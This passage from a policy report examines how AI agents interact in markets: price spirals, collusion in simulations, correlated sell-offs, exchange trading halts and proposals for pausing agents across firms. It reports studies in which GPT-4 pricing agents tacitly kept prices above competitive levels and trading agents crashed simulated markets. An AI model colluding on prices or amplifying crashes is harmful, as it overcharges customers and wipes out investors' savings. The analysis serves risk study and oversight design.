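No person could have stepped in during those 14 seconds. The contest ended when the next block arrived, which would have happened whatever the bots did. Sealed bids would remove the loop, because bots couldn't read and react to each other's bids. Daian and colleagues expected sealed bids to become the norm on blockchains where it is known in advance who will assemble the next block.

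### Shopping agents that switch together

Buyers' agents can create a loop without bidding. In the price-switching cycle that Reid and colleagues describe, the agents all keep moving to the cheapest seller. Whether this raises prices or only makes them swing depends on what the abandoned sellers do.

In a made-up example, 9,000 agents buy electricity for their owners from sellers A, B and C. Each month every agent chooses the cheapest seller. That seller has to buy extra power to serve them all, so it raises its price by $6, while the other two cut theirs by $3 to win customers back.

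| Month | A | B | C | All 9,000 agents choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $101 | $102 | A |
| 2 | $106 | $98 | $99 | B |
| 3 | $103 | $104 | $96 | C |
| 4 | $100 | $101 | $102 | A |

After three months the prices are back where they started, and every customer has changed seller each month. If sellers didn't cut their prices after losing their customers, A would still cost $106 after three months, B would cost $107 and C $108. The lowest price would have risen by $6 and would rise by another $6 every three months.

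The cause is again a delay, since all the agents choose A before its price reflects their choice. If they switched one at a time, and A's price rose towards $106 as they arrived, A would cost as much as B after 1,500 had switched. The next agent would have no reason to choose A, and the surge would stop.

Reid and colleagues suggest mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, which would slow the cycle and give people longer to respond. However, a uniform delay may not reduce the swings, because all 9,000 agents would still act at the same time. Delays would work better if they varied and each agent rechecked the price before committing.

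### High prices that stay put

Feedback can also do harm by keeping prices steady. Suppose two shops both charge $15 for something that would cost $10 if they competed fully. If one cuts its price, the other follows, so neither gains many customers and both soon return to $15. The price looks stable, but customers pay $5 too much.

This can happen without any agreement between the shops. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* found this in simulations with Q-learning, an older technique in which programs learn by trial and error. The programs learned to punish a price cut for a while and then gradually return to high prices. Reid and colleagues also cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Where two or three competing stations adopted pricing software, their margins rose by roughly 36 percent. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that would add about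 €1.44 to a 50-litre tank, which few drivers would notice.

Language models can arrive at high prices without the long training that Q-learning needs. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The instructions asked for long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation, but prices rose above the competitive level. One version of the instructions added that a lower price usually sells more, and another repeated the importance of profit. The second version led to higher prices, with profits close to those of a monopoly. A later version of the study also found above-competitive prices with GPT-5.2.

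Newer work suggests that the setup matters as much as the model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could sustain high prices when they set a price every round and saw the full history, including their rival's prices. Agents that received summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing only every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) adds that high prices are harder to sustain when one firm is less patient than the other, because the impatient firm has more to gain from an immediate price cut. Real competitors often differ in such ways, so experiments with two identical agents may exaggerate the problem.

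When prices stay steadily high, there is no single moment at which someone must step in. The harm accumulates with each sale, and $T_{\text{detect}}$ can run to years because prices never jump. The sellers are best placed to stop it, but they profit from it.

### What one seller can do alone

A single seller can usually stop a price spiral between two programs. If profnath had capped its price at $200, it would have reached the cap in the third round after $106.23, and bordeebook's price would have stopped at about $254. Each seller's price depended on the other's, so limiting one limited both. Either seller could have set a cap without the other's permission, so $T_{\text{agree}}$ was zero.

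Fish and colleagues note that many commercial pricing tools let a firm set a minimum and a maximum price. A minimum based on cost protects the seller from selling its whole stock for too little, which is a more expensive mistake than pricing too high.

A sanity check needs to compare a price with something outside the loop. In the book spiral, comparing each new price with the used copies at $35.54, or with the seller's own price from the previous month, would have revealed the problem immediately. Comparing it with the competitor's price wouldn't have stopped the spiral, because the two prices never differed by more than about 27 percent.

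Limiting how fast a program can change its price slows the escalation but doesn't stop it. If profnath had raised its price by at most 5 percent a day, both prices would have doubled about every 14 days instead of every three, giving an employee more chances to notice. Reid and colleagues recommend that firms also limit how often an agent can act and how much it can spend in total, although they acknowledge that the right thresholds are hard to find.

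Bichler and colleagues mention that some vendors offer agents that prepare price changes for a person to approve. Such approval suits a shop that changes a price once a day, but at one change every 30 seconds, the person would have to review 2,880 changes a day for a single product.

One seller's price limits do less when many sellers react to one another. If one seller stops at $200, two others can keep raising each other's prices, but the spiral does less harm because customers can still buy from the first. When sellers' agents undercut one another, a seller with a sensible minimum price loses sales until the others run out of stock or money.

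These limits work worst against a shared shock, in which many agents respond to the same event rather than to each other. Suppose a data provider mistakenly reports that wholesale coffee has become 20 percent more expensive, and 1,000 shops' agents each raise their prices by 15 percent. Each increase could be within that shop's limits. A shop that checks the report can keep its own prices down, but the other 999 will still raise theirs because they are responding to the report, not to that shop's prices.

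Having more shops doesn't help either if they all make the same error. If 1,000 shops made independent pricing errors, typically of about $10, the errors would largely cancel out, and the average price would be off by only about 32 cents. But if they all made the same $10 error, the average would be off by $10, however many shops there were. Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this for agents exposed to a common shock.

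Feedback can then make the shared error larger. In their model, if each agent also copies 60 percent of the average move, a shared $10 error becomes

$$\frac{10}{1 - 0.6} = 25 \text{ dollars}$$

If the shops stopped copying one another, the extra $15 would disappear. The original $10 would remain until they corrected the data or stopped using the same source.

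## Do agents built on similar models act alike?

The 1,000 coffee shops raised their prices together because they relied on the same wrong report. Agents with different owners can also act alike because they run on the same language model, or on models that react similarly. This is called correlated behaviour. In experiments, different models reacted very similarly to bad news, but less so to falling prices.

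### Moving together without contact

Suppose 400 investors, all strangers, each use an agent to manage shares in the same company. The agents run on a few models and read the same news, and every owner has told their agent to protect their savings. When a report of falling sales appears, most of the agents may sell within minutes without copying one another. Each owner sees only their own agent's sale, which looks sensible.

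Of the 15 published trading systems that *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reviewed, 12 use models from one family. Xia and colleagues think it plausible that agents with similar models would reach their stop-loss limits together and all sell at once.

This shortens the window for intervention because the agents act at the same time instead of one after another. If ten agents pass a mistake along and each takes four minutes, stopping the third protects the seven after it. If all ten react to the same report, they act within the same four minutes, and stopping one doesn't stop the other nine. $T_{\text{final}}$ is then about as long as one decision, however many agents there are, while $T_{\text{agree}}$ grows with every owner who has to be persuaded.

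### Following the crowd

Some evidence suggests that language models herd less than people. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, used four language models to repeat an experiment that two economists had run with 32 finance professionals in London. Traders took turns to buy or sell an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader could see all earlier trades and had a private hint that was right 70 percent of the time. In one version the price adjusted fully after each trade, and in the other it adjusted slowly.

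| | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Full price adjustment: followed their own hint | 46% | 61% |
| Full price adjustment: made the same trade whatever the hint | 19% | 9% |
| Slow price adjustment: followed their own hint | 51% | 97% |
| Slow price adjustment: made the same trade whatever the hint | 12% | 0% |

Even the 9 percent wasn't herding, since in those cases the models traded against the crowd.

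When prices adjusted slowly, following the crowd would have been the better choice in 37 percent of the models' decisions, but they never followed it. Hansen and Lee changed the prompt to tell the models when herding was optimal. The models then herded in 47 percent of decisions, and their expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. Telling a model that it was a professional trader trained to maximize profit changed little. The higher earnings would give a firm a reason to teach its agents to herd, but it would need to know when herding is profitable, which is much harder outside a laboratory.

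Hansen and Lee define herding narrowly, as ignoring one's own information to follow others, and do not consider the effects of shared models. Agents can avoid herding in this sense and still act alike. In one round, every agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to trade on a bad hint. A 30 percent chance of 100 is worth 30, which was the price, so they expected no gain from trading.

The experiment also gave each trader a separate hint, so one trader's bad hint didn't mislead the rest. When everyone has the same information, as the coffee shops did, an error in it can mislead them all, even if each trusts its own information.

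In another test, Hansen and Lee made red the signal for good news and green for bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as before. About a quarter of decisions across the four models were wrong, but in a market where every agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every decision would have been wrong. These models are old, and current ones may handle the colours easily, but agents running on the same model will still share its weaknesses.

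### How alike different models are

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether models from different companies also act alike. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the share's true value, recent price movements and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and true value could explain, then measured how closely the remaining parts matched between models.

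If these remaining parts have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average across $N$ agents is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance for a single agent. The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second doesn't. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for one model and a floor of 0.010 for any number of them. Adding models therefore never helps more than having about two independent ones would.

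More capable models, as measured by general tests unrelated to trading, matched each other more closely. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If this holds generally, buying from different suppliers gives less protection than it seems to, and the problem will grow as models improve.

The evidence for the effect of capability is fairly thin because all 21 pairs come from the same seven models. The evidence for the effect of the supplier is even thinner. Ross and colleagues list eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of these include only three pairs from the same company. But they also cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, in which models agreed on roughly 60 percent of their wrong answers. If a firm has a second model check its agent's orders, the second model will therefore probably miss many of the same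 mistakes.

Other experiments found more variety. *Machine Spirits* (2026) put 15 language models into simulated asset markets and found a wide range of behaviour. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that language models were less prone than Q-learning programs to behaviour resembling a bank run, but also more varied and harder to predict.

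In *Machine Spirits*, even markets with a mix of models could swing widely without any outside shock, and agents that raised their own profits sometimes made the swings worse.

### Right together and wrong together

Acting alike helps when the agents are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one share whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. The agents saw an estimate of this value, and the other traders bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the true value as agents replaced more of the random traders. When only agents traded, the average error was $1.33 to $2.10, depending on the model.

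Ross and colleagues then misled every agent with the same commentary in each round, telling them that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. This time, the price became less accurate as agents joined. With only agents, the error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The share of agents' trades that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100 percent with harmless commentary to between 42 and 68 percent with the misleading commentary.

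The test was severe because the commentary was unanimous and constant, and it told the agents to trade on the lower value. Real news is usually more mixed. Each market also used only one model, so the simulation does not show whether a mix of strong models would do worse than a mix of weak ones.

### How many agents it takes

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* measured how many agents it takes to turn an ordinary fall into a crash, defined as a drop of at least 5 percent. Each simulated agent held 300 shares worth $100 each and made a decision every four minutes, with the same odds of buying or selling as a real model showed in tests.

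In one set of runs with no attacker and no false news, an outside investor sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which lowered the price by 2.6 percent when no agents were present. Agents based on DeepSeek V4 Flash often sold after a large fall if they had already lost money. The sale led to a crash in 32 percent of runs with 200 of these agents and in 94 percent with 300. Agents based on Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes bought after a fall, so it took 600 of them to cause a crash in 58 percent of runs. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna never traded on price changes alone, and they made no difference.

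The table shows the average deepest fall after this sale and after a larger one that causes a crash by itself.

| Agents in the market | After the ordinary sale | After the larger sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 on GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 on Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| 400 on DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 divided among the three models | 4.9% | 12.8% |
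| 400 on DeepSeek V4 Flash, with hard limits | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| 400 on DeepSeek V4 Flash, with a fast path | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Mixing the models gave results close to the averages of the three separate markets, 4.6 and 12.4 percent, so it reduced the effect of the worst model but did not eliminate it.

The exact numbers of agents are uncertain because each model had answered only nine times per situation. When the researchers resampled those answers, the share of runs that crashed ranged from 40 to 100 percent with 300 DeepSeek agents and from 0 to 100 percent with 800 Gemini agents.

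The three models differed less in how they responded to bad news. They sold in 77 to 100 percent of cases, and usually sold everything. A single false report therefore crashed the market in about nine out of ten runs with 200 agents, and in every run with 300 or more.

True news could also cause harm. When the company really lost 8 percent of its value, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1 percent below the new value. Their owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. In the market that Ross and colleagues simulated, accurate information had improved prices. A likely reason for the difference is that those agents had an estimate of what the share was worth, so they could tell when it had become too cheap to sell.

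The last two rows of the table show controls that work outside the model. The hard limits capped each agent's holding at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3 percent. The fast path froze new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall. The hard limits worked less well against false news than in the larger crash because agents sold before they had lost anything. With these limits in place, 6 percent of the false-news runs still crashed.

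A loss limit has to stop the agent without selling its shares. When the researchers used limits that sold automatically after a 3 percent loss, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits. The fast path sometimes stops trading unnecessarily, on average 0.6 times in a calm hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents.

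A firm can install both controls without asking anyone, so they need no $T_{\text{agree}}$. But in these runs every agent had them, and a firm that was the only one to adopt them would mostly protect itself.

### From simulated markets to real ones

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building its own simulation, *Project Logos*, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It will compare portfolio managers based on language models with ones that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and has not announced results.

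According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify market volatility, and examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information.

How soon this could matter depends on who uses the agents. Professional traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. Private investors have moved faster. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts at the American broker Robinhood by September 2026.

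The simulated stock was thinly traded. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents for false news to crash the price in every run. That is only 1 percent of Robinhood's accounts, but they would all have to hold the same stock and decide as one model does. Depth also protects against ordinary sales. With twice as many traders looking for bargains, the price fell only 2.2 percent when 400 DeepSeek agents reacted to the ordinary sale.

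Ross and colleagues point out that real markets also have linked assets and traders who adapt, which could make the effects stronger or weaker. The simulations are therefore better evidence of how a crash could happen than of how likely one is.

### Goods and services

Buyers' agents can share habits too. In the Magentic Marketplace simulation, models from several developers favoured the first offer they received. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) had agents trade books on employees' behalf, then repeated each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Two firms' agents may therefore bargain similarly if they use the same model, even with different instructions, although the trial measured the agents' results, not how similarly they bargained.

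Agents that act alike do the most harm where supply is limited. Suppose a cold-weather forecast leads 500 shops' agents to order 100 heaters each from the only wholesaler that can deliver by the weekend. The wholesaler has 20,000 heaters and receives orders for 50,000 within five minutes. Each order is reasonable, and no shop can see the others' orders.

But the wholesaler can see all the orders, and it can still ration the heaters to 40 per shop before the trucks leave. An investor who has sold shares at a low price has no such chance. The shops lose this protection if the wholesaler's own agent accepts every order immediately and buys 30,000 more heaters from a factory.

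Services may lack a natural limit like the wholesaler's stock. Ross and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which hospitals' agents all learn to read ambiguous billing rules in the hospitals' favour, and insurers' agents respond by rejecting more claims. Each bill might pass when checked on its own, while costs rise across the system.

### What variety costs a firm

Ross and colleagues note that every firm wants the most capable model, even if the market would be safer with a mix. In the haggling experiment by Zhu and colleagues, sellers with weaker models received 7 to 14 percent less from a strong buyer. At that rate, a firm with sales of $10 million a year would lose $700,000 to $1.4 million by choosing a weaker model, while most of the benefit of a safer market would go to other firms.

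A firm does gain something by using a different model from other firms. In the larger simulated crash, the owners of 400 DeepSeek agents ended up 6.9 percent behind an investor who kept the shares. But a firm would avoid a loss that large only in a crash, and it would have the disadvantage of a weaker model every day.

Varying the agents' instructions is easier. When the researchers gave the DeepSeek agents five different investor profiles, such as a cautious retiree and a day trader, false news crashed the market in only 4 percent of runs with 200 agents, but in every run with 400. With GPT-5.6 Luna agents, the ordinary sale had been harmless until the profiles instructed some of them to follow price trends. It then crashed the market in every run with 400 agents.

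A firm could instead choose an equally good model from another developer. How much this helps depends on why the agents act alike. Suppose that 30 percent of the variance in their errors comes from the model family, 20 percent from shared news and 50 percent from each agent separately. In a large market where everyone uses one family, half of the variance remains after averaging. With three equally popular families, the remaining share is

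$$\frac{30}{3} + 20 = 30 \text{ percent}$$

More model families would lower it further, but never below the 20 percent that comes from shared news. To reduce that part, firms would need different sources of information, which they can get while keeping their preferred model.

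## How well do trading halts work on exchanges?

A stock or futures exchange can stop all its traders at once, whereas a firm can rarely stop other firms' agents from reacting to the same news. Halts have worked best when willing buyers only needed a moment to place their orders. They have helped less when the news really was bad, and they have sometimes made things worse when one market stopped and a linked one kept trading.

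### Four ways to stop trading

American exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. According to the SEC, the first rules closed all securities markets for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400.

Exchanges now have several layers of trading controls. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) explains the halts that cover the whole market. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) covers the "limit up-limit down" price bands for single stocks, and CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes one futures exchange's short pause. There are also kill switches, which stop a single member from trading.

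| | Market-wide breaker | Price band for one stock | Short pause in futures | Kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it measures** | The S&P 500's fall since the previous close | A stock's price against its average over the past five minutes | A sudden move in a leading contract | No common measure; one member's orders look wrong |
| **Threshold** | 7, 13 or 20 percent | For stocks above $3, usually 5 percent for large companies and 10 percent for others | Set by the exchange | A judgement, or the member's own limits |
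| **Who triggers it** | The exchanges, under common rules | The exchange that lists the stock | The exchange's software | The member or the exchange |
| **How long it lasts** | At least 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at 20 percent | Five minutes, or longer | A few seconds | Until the member can trade safely again |
| **How trading restarts** | By auction | By auction | The software matches the orders that have built up | The member reconnects |

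Suppose the S&P 500 closed at 7,000 yesterday. Trading stops today if the index falls to 6,510, stops again at 6,090, and stops for the rest of the day at 5,600. The first two halts can each happen only once a day, between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. During a halt, traders can cancel their orders and enter new ones for the auction that reopens each stock. The auction collects these orders and sets one price for all the trades, so being a millisecond faster gives no trader an advantage.

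The price bands work more gently. If a large company's shares have averaged $25 over the past five minutes, nobody can trade them below $23.75 or above $26.25. When the lowest offer to sell reaches $23.75, traders have 15 seconds to buy the shares on offer or withdraw them from sale. Otherwise the listing exchange pauses trading for five minutes, and it can extend the pause by another five under the LULD Plan. In 2025, stocks reached the edge of a band in this way 97,195 times, but exchanges paused trading only 10,763 times, or about one time in nine, so the band usually gave traders enough time without a pause.

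A price band can miss a slow fall, as happened in the simulated sell-off after a fake headline. A stock that falls steadily by 1 percent a minute stays only about 2.5 percent below its five-minute average, so it never leaves its band. After half an hour it has nevertheless lost

$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 26 \text{ percent}$$

If the whole S&P 500 fell at that rate, the market-wide circuit breaker would stop trading after a little over seven minutes, because it compares prices with the previous day's close.

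CME Group's short pause stops its software from matching buyers with sellers. In share index futures and several other groups, the pause covers every contract in the group and also stops trading in the related options. Outside American trading hours, a slower safeguard also pauses S&P 500 futures for two minutes if they move more than 3.5 percent within an hour, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

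A kill switch is the narrowest of these tools, since everyone else can keep trading. Knight Capital lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so cutting the firm off after five minutes might have limited the loss to roughly $50 million instead of $460 million, though Knight would still have had to get rid of the unwanted shares.

### Five seconds in 2010

The best-known success is the five-second pause in trading of the E-mini future during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to the futures industry association FIA, CME Group had designed the pause to break a cascade of stop-loss orders. These orders sell automatically once the price drops to a set level, so one sale can trigger the next. During a pause, the price can't fall further, but buyers can still add orders.

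CME Group says the pause brought buyers back by giving traders time to enter, change and cancel orders. The program that had been selling heavily went on selling until 2:51, while the price was already rising, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The pause therefore didn't have to remove the seller, and apparently only had to give buyers time to see that the price was low.

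The timing is strong evidence that the pause helped, but a single event can't show what would have happened without it. The recovery was incomplete. FIA reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but that far fewer orders were waiting near the current price than before, so another large sale could still have moved the market a long way. The pause also didn't cover individual shares.

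A committee advising the two American regulators thought the five-second halt had worked well. But it warned that five seconds might be too short after a big news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. A trader can recognize an obvious bargain in that time, but needs longer to work out how a war or a bank failure affects the value of 500 companies.

### The halts of March 2020

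During the covid pandemic, American exchanges halted all share trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, each time for 15 minutes after the S&P 500 had fallen 7 percent. On three of those days the index still closed below the level that had triggered the halt. The halts were designed to give people time to think about prices before trading, not to keep prices up when the pandemic had really made companies less valuable, so the low closing prices don't mean that the halts failed.

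By that standard, most of the evidence is favourable. The WFE, the exchanges' trade association, studied trading around the halts and found that selling pressure eased afterwards and prices became more informative. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that price swings were larger and gaps between buying and selling prices were wider at first when trading resumed, but trading volume rose and investors bought more of the stocks that had been hit hardest. Both findings can be true if the market is volatile in the first minutes after a halt and then settles. The WFE isn't neutral, because its members run the halts, but the second study also concludes that they helped.

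Chen, a finance researcher whose work MIT Sloan describes, questioned whether the market needed to stop so often during a major economic shock. He and his co-authors compared a model market with a circuit breaker to one without. The breaker generally lowered prices. One plausible reason is that people pay less for a share they may be unable to sell when they most want to. A circuit breaker can therefore lower prices even on days when it isn't triggered, although we can't tell from a model how large that effect is in a real market.

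### Korea's repeated halts

South Korea used its trading halts much more often in 2026. Circuit breakers take effect when its main share index, the KOSPI, falls 8, 15 or 20 percent. The first two stop trading for 20 minutes and lead to a 10-minute auction, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). A weaker safeguard, the sidecar, takes effect sooner, when share index futures move 5 percent and stay there for a minute. It suspends for five minutes any orders from trading programs in the direction of the move. Other investors and futures traders can continue trading.

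*Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) reports that the KOSPI's sidecar had stopped program trading 49 times by late September. The previous record was 26, set during the 2008 financial crisis. On 28 July the index opened 5.26 percent lower and soon triggered a sidecar, but it kept falling and reached the 8 percent circuit breaker. The same thing happened the next day. On 6 November the circuit breaker stopped trading at 9:03 a.m., three minutes after the market opened. It was the tenth such halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

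Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* that critics consider Korea's five-minute sidecar pauses too short to change anyone's mind, and argue that orders pile up during the pause and flood in afterwards. The United States dropped its own sidecars in 1999. Shin Se-don, an economist Lee interviewed, saw the price falls as an inevitable correction after prices had risen too far.

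Frequent halts alone are weak evidence against the rules, since a volatile year would produce them even if each one helped. The failures of 28 and 29 July are stronger evidence against the sidecar, which stopped only some of the sellers. In Hong Kong, by contrast, when a major stock moves too far within five minutes, everyone can keep trading it, but only within a set price range for the next five minutes.

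### Funds without prices on 24 August 2015

Stopping trading in one security can make another harder to price. On the morning of 24 August 2015, American share prices fell sharply, and safeguards against extreme price moves delayed the opening of many stocks on the New York Stock Exchange. Exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share, opened even though nearly half of the securities they held had not started trading, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

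An invented fund shows the difficulty. It was worth $100 a share yesterday, divided equally between two groups of stocks. The first group has opened 6 percent lower, so that half is now worth $47. The second group hasn't opened. If it opens anywhere between unchanged and 20 percent lower, the whole fund is worth between

$$47 + 40 = 87 \text{ and } 47 + 50 = 97 \text{ dollars}$$

Market makers, the firms that continually offer to buy and sell, normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. If that value could fall anywhere in a $10 range, a cautious market maker will bid $87 or not bid at all. If investors sell at $87, the fund can fall out of its own price band, and the exchange then pauses trading in the fund as well.

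Of the 1,278 trading halts that day, 1,058 were in just 327 exchange-traded products, an average of about three each. Eric Noll, who ran the brokerage Convergex, told an SEC advisory committee that market makers often stayed out of the auctions meant to restart trading, which prolonged the cycle of halts (SIFMA, *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*).

The late openings don't explain everything. The price of a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly, even though all Nasdaq stocks had opened on time. And about 80 percent of exchange-traded products had no halt. Still, the day showed that safeguards that apply to each stock separately can leave a fund that depends on hundreds of stocks without a reliable price.

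### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5 percent fall in the CSI 300 share index would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall would close the market for the day. Both halts occurred on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker from the next day.

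China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States and seven in Korea. After the first halt, an investor who needed to sell that day knew that another small fall would make this impossible, so they had a reason to sell at once. But Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, and two days are too few to separate the effect of the breaker from that of the news.

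Economists call this rush the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to pull the price towards it. The opposite is a cooling-off effect, in which traders become more careful as the price nears the threshold. Studies have found both. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) cites evidence of a magnet effect from 439 Taiwanese stocks and from Korea, but also a study of American treasury bond futures in which prices tended to turn back. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports a cooling-off effect. WFE also found that traders held back just before the halts of March 2020.

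The effect of a halt threshold is hard to measure, partly because prices approach it only when something has already gone wrong. Suppose trading halts when an index is down 7 percent. The index takes ten minutes to go from 5 percent down to 6 percent down, then only four minutes to reach 7. Traders may have been rushing to sell before the halt, or the news may have become worse. To tell which, researchers need similar falls in a market without the threshold, and such falls are rare.

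Many of these studies also examine daily price limits, which let people keep trading at any price inside the limit. A halt stops all trading, so findings about price limits may not apply to halts. The evidence does not show that halts generally cause panics, but China's experience is a good reason not to close the market after a fall only slightly larger than the one that pauses it.

### Crypto exchanges on 10 October 2025

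Cryptocurrency exchanges had no common trading halt when prices collapsed on 10 October 2025. A US announcement of large tariffs on Chinese imports triggered the collapse. Within 24 hours, the exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions that traders had built with borrowed money, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). This was the largest single-day liquidation in crypto's history, and Bitcoin fell to 18 percent below its record high.

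Most of these traders use perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains how liquidations, the forced closing of traders' positions, keep an exchange able to pay what it owes. A trader who puts up $1,000 for a $10,000 position loses the whole $1,000 if the price falls by 10 percent. The exchange tries to sell the position before that happens, but the sale pushes the price down and can trigger the next trader's liquidation, much as stop-loss orders triggered one another in 2010.

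If the losing traders' money doesn't cover their losses, the exchange closes profitable positions on the other side, which is called auto-deleveraging. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) dates the start of the cascade to 20:50 UTC. By 21:16, the exchange Hyperliquid was closing many traders' positions this way in a five-minute burst. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts Hyperliquid's auto-deleveraging for the day at about $2.05 billion. Other large exchanges, including Binance, also auto-deleveraged traders under their own rules.

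The 26 minutes between those two times would have been plenty for an automatic halt, but hardly enough for competing exchanges to negotiate one. An exchange that halted alone could have ended up worse off. If it had suspended liquidations while the price elsewhere fell by 15 percent, the trader with $1,000 would have lost $1,500, and someone else would have had to cover the other $500. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) similarly notes that crypto systems often can't wait for people to decide how to cover losses and need a rule that works immediately.

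No one can say how much a halt across exchanges would have reduced losses. The tariffs were real news, so prices would probably have fallen anyway, but a pause might have let buyers return before the next round of forced sales. It is also hard to reconstruct what happened. Hyperliquid runs its liquidations on a system that anyone can read, but Binance no longer publishes data on individual liquidations, as *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes, so researchers have to infer what happened on Binance from the effects on trading.

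### Six conditions for a halt that works

These cases suggest what a successful halt depends on:

1. **A shared number.** Everyone can see that the S&P 500 has fallen 7 percent, so the exchanges can act before anyone knows why. The number also has to move when harm occurs. Knight Capital's errors set off no market-wide halt.

2. **A venue that every order must pass through.** An exchange doesn't have to reach thousands of traders' computers, because it only has to stop matching their orders. Where another route stays open, as it did for ordinary investors during Korea's sidecars, selling can continue.

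3. **Legal authority over the members.** All American stock exchanges and FINRA, the body that oversees brokers, adopted uniform rules for market-wide halts in 2012, according to the Federal Register (2020). When the index reaches the threshold, nobody has to ask the members for consent, so $T_{\text{agree}}$ is practically zero. The arguments about whether the threshold is right take place before and after the crisis.

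4. **Coordination between venues.** If American share trading halts, NYSE's options markets stop too. Coordination is weaker at other times and at the restart. In March 2020 different exchanges reopened at noticeably different times, and the trading firm behind Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* points out that shares and futures lack common halt rules before the normal trading day. One gap is getting smaller. SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approves common price bands for overnight share trading, generally 20 percent on either side, with an expected start on 6 December 2026.

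5. **A state in which stopping is safe.** Someone who owns shares outright still owns them after a 15-minute halt, and has lost only the chance to trade. A person with borrowed money, or an exchange that has to cover that person's losses, may be worse off after every minute of waiting. It also matters what people can still do during the halt. NYSE lets traders cancel waiting orders, so they aren't stuck with a decision they made before the fall.

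6. **A procedure for restarting.** Traders need to know when the market will reopen and how it will find the first price. There also has to be a plan for an auction that fails. On two of NYSE's exchanges, the software widens the range of acceptable prices and tries again after five minutes, while on the main exchange a market maker can run the auction by hand. Overnight the rule is simpler, since a stock that its listing exchange has halted stays closed until the night session ends, when there are likely to be more buyers.

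## Could the agents of many firms be paused together?

A marketplace or a payment network could pause every AI agent that uses it, much as an exchange can halt trading. Nobody can yet do the same across marketplaces, industries and countries. Researchers and officials have suggested how such a wide pause might work, but the broadest proposals depend on institutions that don't exist.

### The proposals

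The most detailed plan comes from Google DeepMind. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine agents trading inside a controlled digital market, with gates between it and the open internet. Software would watch for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in the number of deals or one group of agents taking an unusual share of a resource. It would start by raising fees for the busiest agents or limiting their speed. In the worst case, it would pause all non-essential activity until the problem had been identified and, if necessary, contained.

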